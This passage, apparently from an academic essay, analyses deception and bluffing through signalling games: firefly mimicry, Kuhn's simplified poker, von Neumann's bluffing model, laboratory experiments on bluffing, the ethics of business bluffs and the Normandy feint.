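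The result also depends on the measure. Suppose predators occupy only one area in twelve, mates occupy five, and the other six are empty. A predator's flash then doubles the probability that the adapted male gives to a predator, from 1/12 to 1/6, so under the logarithmic rule he is better informed. But his Brier score gets worse, rising from 1.26 to 1.39, because he now gives a mate a probability of 5/6. Fallis and Lewis have argued elsewhere that the Brier rule is a poor measure, but formal epistemologists haven't agreed on a better one. In *Altruistic Deception*, Birch (2019) doubts that biologists could apply any such rule in the field. He also thinks that a definition of biological deception has a serious problem if it leaves out a case that biologists regard as central.

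A half-adapted male raises a different problem. Suppose that after a flash he puts the probability of a predator at 1/5, when it is really 1/3. He seriously underestimates the danger, so the predator meets the systematic-error test. But the flash raised his estimate from 1/6 to 1/5, so by the logarithmic rule the predator has not misled him.

### What counts as a benefit

Fallis and Lewis also think Skyrms chose the wrong test of benefit. Requiring that the sender benefit is supposed to rule out accidents, because selection or learning preserves misleading signals that help the sender. But a signal can help the sender more than full disclosure would and still be a mistake.

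In their example, a male receives a signal from a female, who is either terrestrial or amphibious, and then chooses between dry land, water and the beach. If an amphibious female imitates the terrestrial signal, he takes her to dry land and she gets 4. If he had known her type, he would have chosen the water and she would have got nothing, so by Skyrms's standard she benefits. But if she had sent a signal that both types use equally often, he would have chosen the beach and she would have got 12. Selection would make the imitation rarer over time, so any that still occurs may well be an accident.

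They therefore require that the sender gain a benefit that explains why the signal persists. The predatory firefly does, because flashing brings her prey she would otherwise miss. They drop the requirement that the receiver be worse off, because it doesn't explain why anyone sends the signal and would exclude white lies.

With these repairs, Fallis and Lewis still find deception in equilibrium. In the version of the mating game where females randomize, an amphibious female sometimes sends the first signal, which mostly comes from terrestrial females. The male's probability that she is amphibious then falls from 1/3 to 2/9, and she gets her maximum payoff of 10. So on their account, the firefly may be deceiving the male even if the two are in equilibrium.

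### Judging the pattern instead of the signal

Some philosophers have tried to define deception by how a signal fits into a wider pattern of use. In a 2011 review of Skyrms's book, Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguished uses of a signal that help maintain the arrangement between senders and receivers from uses that would destroy it if they became more common. He regarded the second kind as deceptive.

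The firefly seems to fit the idea, but it fails Fallis and Lewis's formal test, which asks what would happen if senders in a given state used the signal more often. With the payoffs above, males should stop answering flashes once predators send more than 4/11 of them, or about 36 per cent. If 200 mates are flashing, males should still answer when there are 114 predators, but not when there are 115. Every predator in the example already flashes at every opportunity, so none can flash more often, and by this version of the test they aren't deceiving. To get the expected answer, we have to imagine more predators.

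Their own objection comes from the mating game with randomizing females. An amphibious female who sends the first signal misleads the male, but he would still go to the beach even if all amphibious females sent it every time. If she sends the second signal, she makes him more accurate, but if amphibious females sent it more than 8/9 of the time, he would start choosing the water instead. So whether a use of a signal misleads the male doesn't determine whether it threatens the arrangement.

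Under Gregory McWhirter's 2016 definition, a sender misuses a signal if, coming from her, it indicates the true state more strongly than it does coming from the average sender, and some false state less strongly. The misuse is deception if she also benefits at the receiver's expense. A flash from an average sender indicates a predator with probability 1/3, but a flash from a *Photuris* female indicates one with certainty, so the predator is a deceiver. This works only if we treat predators as a separate group of senders. In many signalling games, "predator" would instead be a state that any sender could be in, and all senders would follow the same rule of flashing when they are willing mates or hungry predators. No sender would then depart from the average. Birch points out that misuse can also be helpful, when a sender has found a way to convey more than others do with the same signal.

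Martínez (2019), in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects to judging signals one at a time. He argues that sender and receiver jointly build a code that turns states of the world into acts, and that each wants the code to serve their own interests. In the original mating game, the equilibrium that is best for females gives them an average of 10 and males 8.67, while the one that is best for males gives females 4.67 and males 10. Martínez describes a code halfway between the two, which gives females 7.33 and males 9.33. Under this code, terrestrial females send the male to the beach 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to dry land. Amphibious females send him to the beach 30 per cent of the time and otherwise to the water. Aquatic females always send him to the water.

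When an amphibious female sends the beach signal, the probability the male assigns to her true type falls from 1/3 to 0.3. She deceives him by Skyrms's definition, and the signal is also misleading by the repaired test. Yet someone who wanted to be fair to both sexes might have designed this code, although the two sides would need some way of holding each other to it because it isn't an equilibrium. Martínez adds that if the females are manipulating the males, then the males are manipulating the females just as much by refusing to go to the beach more often.

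This defence doesn't carry over well to the firefly. With the payoffs above, the 600 males gain 200 in total from answering flashes, so the code is worth having, but they would gain 1,600 if the predators didn't flash. A male shares an interest in the flash with females of his own species but not with the predators. If he could tell which he was facing, he and the predators would share no code. In *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, a reply to Martínez, Davis accepts that everyone communicates strategically, but he still wants to distinguish signals that help others see what matters to their decisions from signals designed to control those decisions.

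### What the flash means

In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis (2021) changed their view of mimicry. They still hold that the receiver learns something true, that he is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic. But they now say that the mimic misleads and deceives him, and they explain this in terms of the signal's propositional content, which is what the signal represents as being the case.

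A signal's content can differ from the information it carries. "Wolf!" means that there is a wolf, even when the boy shouting it is so often wrong that his cry is little evidence of one. It is harder to say how a firefly's flash could get such a meaning, since fireflies have no language. If the flash meant whatever it indicates, it would mean "receptive female or hungry predator", and it would be true whichever of them sent it.

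Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, look for a signal's meaning in the part of the game where sender and receiver want the same thing. In their version, the sender is either a *Photinus* female, who may or may not be ready to mate, or a predatory *Photuris* female, who may or may not be hungry. A male and a *Photinus* female both gain if he approaches only when she is ready. *Photinus* females flash only when they are ready, so a flash means "I am a receptive *Photinus* female". A predator's flash is therefore a false signal, and would be even if predators sent most of the flashes. Skyrms and Barrett note that in some species most alarm calls are false, yet biologists still call them alarm calls.

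Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (2018), reach a similar result from the payoffs. On their account, a signal's meaning is given by the states in which it leaves both sides better off than they would be without signals. The flash benefits a sender who is a ready *Photinus* or a hungry *Photuris*, but it benefits the male only if she is a ready *Photinus*, so that is what the flash means. In *Propositional content in signalling systems* (2014), Birch proposed that a signal means what it would indicate at the nearest equilibrium in which each state has its own signal. The proposals can disagree about other games, but they probably give the firefly's flash much the same meaning.

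Skyrms and Barrett also show how false signals could develop out of honest ones. Their model is based on tufted capuchin monkeys, which sometimes give predator alarms when there is no predator, so that a dominant monkey will flee and leave its food. In the first stage of the simulation, a sender and a receiver learn an honest alarm code by repeating whatever has worked. In the second stage, the sender can also give the alarm when there is no predator but there is something to steal. When this opportunity arose in a quarter of the plays, the sender typically learned to lie when it was safe, and the alarm kept its meaning. When such opportunities were much more common, the lies eventually destroyed the code.

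If the flash has a meaning, the predator's flash is false, but this doesn't tell us whether she deceives the male. The engineer who overstated every cost by the same known amount also sent false signals, and her council worked out the true costs. An adapted male also allows for false flashes, but he can't work out which ones are false, because mates and predators send him exactly the same flash. To explain why she deceives him, we need to look at how the flash affects him as well as what it means.

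Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, argue that an animal's trait deceives if its function is to produce, by partly copying an original, the same internal state in a receiver that the original would have produced, but with false content. The function of the predatory firefly's flash is to put a male into the state that normally represents a mate. A stick insect deceives in the same way by looking like a twig, though it sends no signal in the ordinary sense.

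Under this account, not every mimic deceives. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant, so a bird that has eaten one learns to avoid both. The bird can't tell which species it is looking at, but Artiga and Paternotte regard this as hiding part of the truth, because the shared pattern doesn't have the function of making the bird represent anything false.

Their account needs a theory of what the male's internal state represents. If it represents "mate or predator", then the state is true when he meets a predator, and the original problem remains. They suggest that a state could represent whatever it evolved to detect. That would favour "mate", since males that respond to flashes leave offspring by finding females, not predators. Krstić also defends a definition based on function, but adds that the state must actually mislead. This condition brings back the question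 of whether the adapted male is worse informed than before.

### A lie that everyone has priced in

Davis compares the adapted fireflies to an executive in *Moral Mazes*, a study of corporate managers, who asked whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows that the managers are lying. The males' behaviour already takes the risk of predators into account. Davis thinks we should still call the signal a mating signal rather than a mating-or-luring signal, and he follows Skyrms and Barrett in tying its meaning to its honest use. He argues that deception depends on honest communication as a hole depends on the material around it, so enough deception would leave no honest communication for it to depend on.

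The executive's question does not distinguish between knowing that a particular statement is false and knowing how often such statements are false. A statement that everyone knows is false fools nobody. But the adapted male knows only that a third of flashes are false. He can judge the odds correctly, but this doesn't help him recognize and avoid the predator in front of him.

Some readers of Davis's essay objected that the puzzle is about the wrong probability. The male flies towards the flash because a mate has become more likely, not because a predator has. When a predator is flashing, the probability of a mate should fall, but his estimate of it rises. With the payoffs above, the flash raises his estimate of the flight's value from −0.67 to +0.67, when its actual value in that case is −14.

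In one reader's example, someone is searching for an object that is equally likely to be to the north, east, south or west. Two thirds of witnesses tell the truth, and the rest point in the opposite direction to hinder the search. The object is to the north, but a dishonest witness says "south". The searcher should now give south a probability of 2/3 and north 1/3. The probability of the truth has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, but the searcher walks directly away from the object, and it would be very strange to deny that the witness deceived him.

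Whether the witness and the firefly meet the accuracy test depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If the male distinguishes only between "mate" and "no mate", a predator's flash lowers the probability of the truth from 2/3 to 1/3, and the predator easily meets the test. If he also distinguishes predators from empty areas, she doesn't meet it. The same happens with Ruth, the coin-hiding aunt. When she is competitive and squeezes her empty left fist, Leo's probability that the coin is in her right hand falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But his probability that she is competitive and the coin is on the right rises from 1/6 to 1/3, just as the probability of a predator rises after the flash. Leo wants the coin, so it seems natural to judge the squeeze by how it changes his beliefs about the coin. By the same reasoning, we should judge the flash by how it changes the male's chance of finding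 a mate.

The result of the alternative-message test depends on what else the predator could have done. If she could only flash or stay dark, the flash leaves the male closer to the truth, because he would have assumed a dark area was empty and ruled out a predator. But *Photuris* females also signal to males of their own species. If she could have used that signal here, it would have given her away, so by this test her flash would be deceptive.

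Birch generalizes the point about the male's reasons into a definition of deception. A signal deceives if it leads the receiver to do something he does only because it benefits him in some other situation, and if the signal makes that other situation more probable. Selection must also have preserved the sender's strategy partly because receivers respond this way. The predator meets these conditions against both naive and adapted males, since males approach flashes because doing so benefits them when there is a mate.

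Birch's definition and the repaired accuracy test give opposite answers in the mating game too. An amphibious female who sends the signal that terrestrial females usually send makes the male less accurate, so Fallis and Lewis call it deception. By Birch's conditions she is not exploiting him, because he goes to the beach, which is a good place to mate with either type, and he would have gone there after the other signal too. Birch's answer seems better in both games, because the amphibious female's signal doesn't change what the male does, while the firefly's signal brings a male to a predator.

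Unlike Skyrms, Birch allows for deception that helps the receiver. Pied babblers, birds of southern Africa, make a purring call when they feed their young, and the nestlings learn to expect food when they hear it. After a predator alarm, adults make the same call without offering food, and the fledglings come to them, away from the danger. The fledglings come because the call has meant food in the past, so the call meets Birch's conditions for deception even though it may save their lives.

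These conditions are meant for biology, and under them many people who merely keep quiet would count as deceivers. A car owner who hides a bad report gets a better price because many silent owners have no report. If half of all owners have no report, her silence raises the probability that she has none from 50 to 71 per cent. By Birch's reasoning, she deceives the buyer about whether she has a report, even though her silence makes his estimate of the car more accurate.

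## The bluff in three-card poker

Much like the predatory firefly, a poker player who bets on a bad hand sends a signal that usually comes from someone else, in this case a player with good cards. Her opponent has to respond without knowing whether her hand is good. But he chose to play, he knows that she may be bluffing, and he can bluff too, so many people would say that he isn't deceived at all.

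Real poker is hard to analyse because it has 2,598,960 possible five-card hands, so theorists use much smaller versions. The best known, which Kuhn introduced in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* in 1950, has two players, three cards and one size of bet.

### The game and its solution

Two players, Nora and Sam, each put one chip, the ante, into the pot and get one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king, with the king highest. The third card stays face down. Nora moves first and can either bet another chip or check, which means passing without betting. If she bets, Sam can fold and lose his ante, or call by matching her chip, in which case the higher card wins the pot. If she checks, Sam can check or bet. If he checks, the higher card wins the antes. If he bets, Nora has to call or fold.

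Some of these choices are easy. Nobody should fold a king or call with a jack. Betting a queen gains nothing, because a jack would fold and a king would call. That leaves only a few real decisions, and Kuhn found every equilibrium. Nora picks any number *a* from 0 to 1/3, and play goes like this:

| | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's first move | bets with probability *a* | checks | bets with probability 3*a* |
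| Nora, if she checked and Sam bet | folds | calls with probability *a* + 1/3 | calls |
| Sam, after a check | bets with probability 1/3 | checks | bets |
| Sam, after a bet | folds | calls with probability 1/3 | calls |

Betting a jack is a bluff. Kuhn's name for checking a king is underbidding, and poker players call it slow-playing.

As with the penalty kick, each player's mixture leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. Suppose Nora has the jack. If she checks, she loses her ante whatever Sam holds. If she bets and Sam has the king, he calls and she loses 2. If he has the queen, he calls one time in three, so her average result is

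1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 1 = 0

The king and the queen are equally likely, so a bet is worth (−2 + 0)/2 = −1, the same as a check. If Sam called with queens more often, she would never bluff, and if he called less often, she would always bluff.

Now suppose Sam has the queen and Nora bets. She must have the jack or the king, and she bets kings three times as often as jacks, so the probability of a jack is *a*/(*a* + 3*a*) = 1/4. Calling is then worth

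1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × (−2) = −1

which is what he loses by folding. He is indifferent too.

The same calculations explain the other two mixtures. Sam also bets kings three times as often as jacks, so when Nora has checked a queen and he bets, she is indifferent between calling and folding. Her calling rate of *a* + 1/3 makes him indifferent between bluffing and checking with a jack. The more often she bets her kings, the fewer she checks and the more tempting a bluff becomes, so she has to call more often with a queen.

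On average Nora loses 1 with a jack and 1/3 with a queen, and wins 7/6 with a king, whether she bets it or checks it. The average over the three cards is

(−1 − 1/3 + 7/6) / 3 = −1/18

So she loses about one chip every 18 hands, whatever value of *a* she picks. Kuhn thought she probably loses because she has to take the initiative.

### What a bet tells Sam

Let *a* be 1/6, and take 120 deals in which Sam has the queen. Nora has the jack in 60 of them and the king in the other 60. She bets 10 of the jacks and 30 of the kings, so a quarter of her 40 bets are bluffs. Of her 80 checks, 50 come from jacks. Sam's probability that she has the jack starts at 1/2, falls to 1/4 after a bet and rises to 5/8 after a check. Weighted by how often she bets and checks, the two later probabilities average to 1/2, and Sam's belief about how often she bluffs is correct.

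When Nora bets, the probability that Sam gives to her actual card goes from 1/2 to 3/4 if she holds a king, and to 1/4 if she holds a jack. Her bluff can help her only by making a king look more likely, so she meets the intention test if a shift in probabilities counts as a false belief.

But the bluff misleads Sam only if he has the queen. If he has the king, he knows that Nora has the jack or the queen, and since she never bets a queen, he can infer from her bet that she has the jack. Nora doesn't know which card Sam has. Averaged over the two possibilities, her bluff raises the probability he assigns to her actual card from 1/2 to 5/8. Under the logarithmic measure of accuracy, the gain if he has the king exactly cancels the loss if he has the queen. Under the Brier rule, the loss is slightly larger than the gain, and his average score worsens from 0.50 to 0.56.

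It seems wrong to judge the bluff in advance, though by that measure it hardly misleads Sam. A bluff can't work if Sam has the king, because he always calls with it, so when Nora bluffs she is hoping that he has the queen.

### A bluff that earns nothing extra

The accuracy test also requires the signal to benefit its sender, which is a problem because with a jack Nora loses one chip on average whether she bluffs or checks. If the bluff doesn't benefit her, the test can't count it as deception, even when it makes Sam fold a better card.

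Most of the difficulty disappears if we consider Sam's two possible cards separately. Against a queen, the bluff is worth 0 instead of −1, so she gains a chip. Against a king, it is worth −2 instead of −1, so she loses one. She gains exactly when the bluff misleads him and loses when it informs him. A test that measures accuracy case by case should measure benefit that way too, and the bluff then passes.

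Fallis and Lewis wanted the benefit to explain why senders keep using the signal. That is harder to show in Nora's case, because in equilibrium she does just as well with a jack whether or not she bluffs. But if she bet every king and no jacks, Sam would fold every queen once he understood this, and her average loss would at least double, to 1/9 or more. A bluff would then be very profitable, because it would succeed against every queen. Bluffing is therefore profitable when she does it too rarely, and stops being profitable when she does it often enough. She benefits from the policy of sometimes bluffing, though no single bluff has to be profitable.

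Nora can also stop bluffing without lowering her expected payoff, provided that she stops betting kings as well. In this equilibrium, where *a* = 0, she checks every card, so her first move purely withholds information and leaves Sam's beliefs about her card unchanged.

Sam has no such equilibrium. If he never bet a jack, Nora would fold her queens whenever he bet, and his average gain of 1/18 would become a loss of 1/18 even if he played everything else as well as possible. He needs to bluff because he acts last. Nora can check a king and still win a second chip if Sam bets, but if Sam checks a king after Nora has checked, the hand is over and he wins only her ante. To win more, he has to bet his kings, and Nora will call with a queen only if he sometimes bets a jack.

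The stakes matter as well. Kuhn solved the game for other sizes of bet, and his formulas give these results, with Nora's winnings measured in antes:

| Size of the bet | How often Nora bets a jack | How often Sam bets a jack | Nora's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the ante | 1/5 | 1/5 | −1/60 |
| Equal to the ante | anything from 0 to 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/18 |
| One and a half antes | never | 3/7 | −1/28 |
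| Two antes | never | has no need to | 0 |

Nora can choose whether to bluff only when the bet equals the ante. If the bet is smaller, she has to bluff, and if it is larger, she never does. When the bet is twice the ante, even Sam doesn't need to bluff, because being caught costs so much that Nora can safely fold every queen. Bluffing is therefore not inevitable in a game with hidden cards and opposed interests.

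### Charades and bluffs

Sobel defines a bluff by asking what the sender would do if the receiver knew her private information. An act *m* is a charade in state θ if some other act *n* would then serve her better:

U(θ, m, y(θ, m)) < U(θ, n, y(θ, n))

Here U is the sender's payoff, and y(θ, m) is how a receiver who knows θ responds to *m*. A bluff is a charade that is also deceptive by the alternative-message test.

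Someone who takes an expensive degree only to prove her ability is engaged in a charade, because she wouldn't take it if employers could already see that ability. She isn't bluffing, because the degree leads employers to the right conclusion about her. The engineer who advised the council on its bridge can't be engaged in a charade. If the council knew the true cost, it would ignore what she said, so no message would be better than any other.

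Nora's bet with a jack is both a charade and deceptive, so it counts as a bluff, as it should. It is a charade because if Sam had the queen and could see her jack, he would call, and she would lose 2 instead of the 1 she loses by checking. It is deceptive because, with *a* = 1/6, Sam gives the jack a probability of 1/4 after her bet, when he would have given it 5/8 after a check.

Slow-playing a king, by contrast, is deceptive but isn't bluffing by Sobel's definition. If Sam holds a queen, he gives the king a probability of 3/8 after a check, but would give it 3/4 after a bet. If he could see the king, he would never put in a second chip, and Nora would win one chip whether she bet or checked, so she isn't engaged in a charade. The conclusion that she isn't bluffing depends on this exact tie in a very small game. Sobel mentions an auction model by Johannes Hörner and Nicolas Sahuguet in which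 overbidding by weak players and underbidding by strong ones both count as bluffs.

The alternative-message test counts Nora as deceiving Sam even in the equilibrium where she always checks. Sam must still plan to call a bet with exactly one queen in three. If he planned to call more often, she would start betting her kings, and if less often, her jacks. He is willing both to call and to fold with a queen only if, after a bet, he would put the probability that she has a jack at 1/4. So when Nora has a king and Sam has a queen, a bet would have brought him closer to the truth than her check does. The engineer could escape such a verdict if her council read an unused phrase differently, but here the payoffs determine how Sam must read a bet that Nora never makes. It seems a stretch to say that a player whose first move never reveals anything deceives her opponent each time she picks up a king.

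Sobel claims more generally that mixed equilibria of zero-sum games are typically deceptive if the receiver sees what a privately informed sender does. To see why, suppose there are only two states, and Nora sometimes bets a jack and sometimes checks it. If the two acts leave Sam with different beliefs, one must leave him further from the truth than the other, and she sometimes chooses that one.

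"Typically" allows for exceptions. The aunt who always wants to keep the coin has private information, and she squeezes a fist at random where her nephew can see it. But he learns nothing from either squeeze, so by this test she doesn't deceive him. The claim doesn't cover the penalty kicker, because the keeper has to dive before he can learn anything from the kick.

### Bluffing without randomizing

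Sobel adds that bluffs don't arise in two-player zero-sum games if the players use pure strategies. Yet the most famous model of bluffing, in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), has an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave two motives for bluffing. A player may want to look strong when her hand is weak, so that her opponent folds. Or she may want to look weak when her hand is strong, since opponents who know that she bluffs will call. Nora's bluffs serve both purposes in the three-card game. They make her opponent fold a queen two times in three, and they raise the value of betting a king from 1 to 7/6.

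Only the first motive depends on Sam having a false belief about the card she is holding when she bluffs. The second works best if he calls, sees the jack and correctly concludes that she doesn't always have a king when she bets. In equilibrium he knows this before the first deal, so she doesn't give him a false impression of her habits. He learns less from her bets than he would if she never bluffed, which is closer to withholding.

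In their model, a hand is a number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. Nora can bet a fixed amount or check, but after a check the players compare hands at once, so Sam never gets to bet. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, solve the game by looking for the hands at which a player is indifferent. Suppose the bet is 2 chips, the same as the two antes together. Nora bets if her hand is below *a* or above *b*, where *a* is now a cut-off, and Sam calls if his is above *c*. If we treat the antes as a prize that belongs to neither player yet, the three conditions are

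Sam at *c*, calling or folding: 4*a* = 2(1 − *b*)

Nora at *a*, betting or checking: 2*c* − 2(1 − *c*) = 2*a*

Nora at *b*, betting or checking: 2*c* + 4(*b* − *c*) − 2(1 − *b*) = 2*b*

The solution is *a* = 1/9, *b* = 7/9 and *c* = 5/9. Nora wins 1/9 of a chip per hand on average, and no other fixed bet size would earn her as much.

She bluffs with her worst hands. Ferguson and Ferguson explain that it hardly matters which bad hand she bluffs with, because she expects to lose with any of them if Sam calls. But her hand matters a lot when she checks, because a middling one often wins the comparison.

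In an earlier model by Émile Borel, a player who doesn't bet has to fold, so she has no such reason to save her middling hands. With the same bet of 2, she should bet every hand above 1/2 and half of those below it. She can choose that half by tossing a coin or by a fixed rule without changing the value of the game. Ferguson and Ferguson recommend bluffing with the better half because doing so works best against an opponent who calls too often.

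In von Neumann's game, Nora's bluffs also earn more than checking would. A hand of 0 never wins after a check, but betting it earns 2/9 of a chip more on average. The advantage shrinks as the hand improves and disappears only when the hand reaches 1/9.

Suppose that she has a hand of 0.05 and bets, as she always does with that hand. She bets only a third of her hands, so the bet makes 0.05 three times as likely to Sam as it was before. If she had checked, he would have ruled it out. No other signal would have brought him closer to the truth, so by Sobel's definition she isn't deceiving him and therefore isn't bluffing.

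This can't be the right way to look at it, because Sam, with a hand of 0.5, wants to know whether it beats Nora's. Before she acts, the probability that it does is 1/2. It falls to 1/3 after a bet, so he folds, and would have risen to 0.58 after a check. If we count only two states, "Sam is ahead" and "Nora is ahead", the bet is plainly misleading, and both the accuracy test and Sobel's test find deception. The male firefly raised the same problem, since what mattered to him was whether he would find a mate.

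### More than one size of bet

Nora's fixed rule works only because she has only one bet size. Norman (2012), in *Bluffing as a Mixed Strategy*, proves that von Neumann and Morgenstern's equilibrium disappears if she can choose between even two. Suppose she uses only the larger bet, and Sam has to decide how often he would call the smaller one. No calling rate removes every reason for her to switch to it. If he calls often enough to stop her from bluffing with her worst hands, she will do better with some middling hands by making the small bet than by checking, because he will call with worse ones.

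In 1959 Donald Newman solved the game for bets of any size. Nora checks hands between 1/7 and 4/7. Above 4/7 she bets more the stronger her hand is, and with each hand below 1/7 she bets the same amount as she would with one particular strong hand, so she still doesn't randomize. Norman argues that this isn't a proper equilibrium, because Sam's beliefs after a bet wouldn't support his calling rule. In Norman's own solution, Nora bets a random amount with hands below 1/7. She loses nothing by this, because Sam's calling rule makes every size of bluff worth the same with any of these hands. Norman thinks this also fits our intuition that a poker player makes a big bluff with a terrible hand only some of the time.

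The objection to Newman seems too strong, though. It would hold if a bet were equally likely to come from the weak hand and the strong hand that share it. In Newman's formulas, however, the range of strong hands that bet around 2 chips is twice as wide as the range of weak ones. A bet of 2 is therefore a bluff one time in three, the rate that leaves Sam indifferent between calling and folding.

Sam therefore faces the same odds in both solutions. Nora can choose her bluffs according to her cards or at random, and he can't tell which she is doing. If her bluffs deceive him in one solution, it would be very odd to say that they don't in the other.

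### How people bluff

People playing simplified poker for money don't follow the equilibrium closely. Rapoport and colleagues (1997), in *Randomization and Adaptive Learning in a Simplified Poker Game*, had thirty pairs play three zero-sum games in which only one player had private information. The informed players bluffed less often, and the uninformed players called more often, than they would in equilibrium. The equilibrium predictions failed for individuals and for the group as a whole. A model in which players gradually come to repeat whatever has paid off better tracked how the rates of bluffing and calling changed.

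The two errors aren't equally foolish. If an opponent calls too often, bluffing less is the right response, just as Nora should stop bluffing if Sam calls with more than a third of his queens. The callers have no such excuse, because someone who faces few bluffs ought to fold more. If they called because they expected more bluffs than they got, then they were wrong on average about how their opponents played, but in the direction of too much suspicion. They lost money to honest bets. (They may also have called out of curiosity, or because folding is dull.)

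Van Essen and Wooders (2013) found the opposite error among bluffers in *Blind Stealing*. Their deck had one ace and three kings. The first player put in 1 chip and the second put in 2, and the first player could then bet 3 more or fold. If the second player called, an ace won the pot and two kings split it. In equilibrium, the first player always bets with the ace and bets with a king half the time, while the second always calls with the ace and calls with a king three-quarters of the time. For a second player holding a king, the probability that the first player has the ace is 1/3 before a bet and 1/2 after one.

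Bluffing is valuable in this game. The first player gains 1/8 of a chip per hand in equilibrium, but would lose 1/4 if the second player could see the first player's card.

Van Essen and Wooders recruited 34 students who played poker online and 42 who had no experience of the game. Pairs played up to 200 hands for a $50 prize. Both groups bet too often, though the experienced players did so less. The novices also called too often, while the experienced players called at the equilibrium rate. The novices improved with practice, and in the second half of the session their rates no longer differed significantly from those of the experienced players. Individuals in both groups still varied more than the theory predicts.

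Some of the experienced players also shared poker websites' records of their games. Those who bet aggressively online did so in the laboratory too, unlike the footballers who didn't connect a card game with taking penalties. The familiar setting may explain the difference. Van Essen and Wooders used the vocabulary and betting positions of real poker, whereas Rapoport and colleagues had presented their game largely in abstract terms. This may also partly explain why one group of subjects bluffed too much and the other too little, but the games differed in other ways.

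When the second player calls at the equilibrium rate, a first player with a king does equally well by betting or folding, so the experienced players could bluff too often without losing chips. Their only risk was that an opponent would notice and call more.

### Agreeing to be bluffed

Sam knew when he sat down that the rules allow bluffing. In a 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article, Albert Carr used poker to defend bluffing in business, and endorsed the view that a falsehood stops being one when everyone knows the truth isn't expected. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Honour Among Thieves* compares poker with boxing. Hitting people is normally wrong, but boxers agree to let each other do it during a bout. Poker players similarly have an implicit contract that lets them lie to one another during play. The contract doesn't cover a lie told between rounds, so a player who falls for one has good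 reason to be angry.

The comparison with boxing supports the claim that a bluff does Sam no wrong, but not the claim that he isn't deceived, since a boxer who has agreed to be punched still gets punched. If anything, it suggests that Sam is deceived, because players would hardly need a contract that permits deception if nothing they did at the table could deceive anyone. People who pay to see a conjuror likewise agree to be fooled, and expect to be.

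Carr argues instead that nobody takes a bet at face value, because everyone knows it may be a bluff. This is true of Sam, who still gives the jack a probability of 1/4 after a bet. But the bet lowers that probability from 1/2, and because of that change he folds a queen two times in three. If knowing the rules made him immune to bluffs, he would ignore bets.

The argument from expectations works better for table talk. Suppose Nora says "I've got the king" while holding the jack. By the definition used for the biased adviser, she is lying, though her bet alone can't be a lie, because a chip has no accepted meaning. Thomas Carson's account of lying requires the speaker to vouch for what she says, and a poker player in the middle of a hand doesn't. On that account she isn't lying, though she may be trying to deceive. If Sam expects her to say the same thing whatever she holds, he learns nothing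 from it, so any attempt to deceive him this way fails.

Some writers want to extend the permission beyond games. The mathematician László Mérő combined game theory with Kant's ethics to argue that bluffing is acceptable in everyday life. But people outside a game often don't know that bluffing is going on, and even if they do, nothing guarantees that they will reach equilibrium. In the three-card game, how often a player should bluff depends on the size of the bet, which everyone can see. Someone selling a business or looking for a job usually doesn't know what the other side stands to lose. If the other side bluffs more often than she expects, she makes a systematic error, which Sam doesn't.

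The Theology of Work Project objects to Carr on similar grounds. People in business haven't all chosen to be at the table, can't always leave, and don't all know the rules. It adds that a fair bluff against someone who understands the situation can be hard to tell from the exploitation of someone who doesn't. Poker has the same problem when a beginner who knows only the order of the hands sits down with regulars. He has agreed to the same rules as everyone else, but if he assumes that people bet only when they have good cards, he is wrong on average, and the regulars' bluffs deceive him by the systematic-error test as well as by the others.

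*Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993), by Carson, discusses a plainer case. A man selling a house tells a buyer that 90,000 is the lowest price he will accept, though he knows he would take less. Carson doesn't deny that this is a lie on standard definitions. He defends such statements when the seller has good reason to believe that the buyer is doing the same. This argument is closer to self-defence than to consent, so it doesn't depend on what people in the property market generally expect. If the buyer has been frank about what he can afford, and the seller has no reason to doubt him, the seller can't use this defence, even if everyone else in the market is bluffing.

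## The feint before an attack: equilibrium play and mistaken opponents

Armies bluff too, usually by pretending to attack one place so that the enemy will leave another poorly defended. The best-known feint came before the Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) describes how the Allies, having chosen Normandy, tried to convince the Germans that they were coming to Calais. They invented an army group under General Patton, gave it plywood aircraft, inflatable tanks and rubber landing craft, and sent coded radio messages for the Germans to intercept. They also held real manoeuvres nearby, fed false information to known enemy agents, and dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. The German high command took the Normandy landing for a diversion and kept nineteen divisions at Calais after the invasion had begun.

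The Germans had good reason to suspect a trick. Hendricks and McAfee note that Calais was the natural place to land, with short supply lines and plenty of roads, and that both sides knew it. A rational defender should presumably ignore anything an enemy wants him to see, so it isn't obvious why feints ever work.

### Preparations that give something away

Hendricks and McAfee explain that an army can't prepare an attack without revealing something about it. If the Germans ignored Allied preparations, the Allies would spend nothing on a decoy and would prepare openly for the real landing, so the Germans would do better to start watching. In equilibrium, the Germans have to take some notice of the preparations.

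In a simple version of the model, only one of the two places matters. The Allies know which, but the Germans consider each equally likely. The Allies commit a share x of their forces to the true target and use the rest as a decoy at the other place. German intelligence then names one place as the target. It is right with probability p(x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x does and equals 1/2 when the Allies divide their forces evenly. The Allies' payoff is their share of forces at the true target minus the Germans' share there.

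Suppose first that German intelligence is poor, with p(x) = 1/2 + 4(x − 1/2)³. Suppose also that extra troops at one place are worth less and less to the Germans, so that they do best to divide their forces in proportion to the odds. If they send a share g to the place that the report names, the Allies' average payoff is

x − [p(x) g + (1 − p(x))(1 − g)]

Moving slightly more of the army to the true target gains the Allies one unit per unit moved. It also makes a correct report more likely, which costs them p′(x)(2g − 1). They do best where the gain equals the cost:

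p′(x)(2g − 1) = 1

In equilibrium g must also equal p(x), because p(x) is how often the report is right. Both conditions hold when x is about 0.90 and g is about 0.76.

The Allies therefore commit a tenth of their forces to a decoy in every campaign, and the Germans know it. The report is still wrong in 24 campaigns out of 100, and the Allies' average payoff is 0.27. Without the decoy, they would get 0.24 until the Germans noticed the change, and nothing afterwards.

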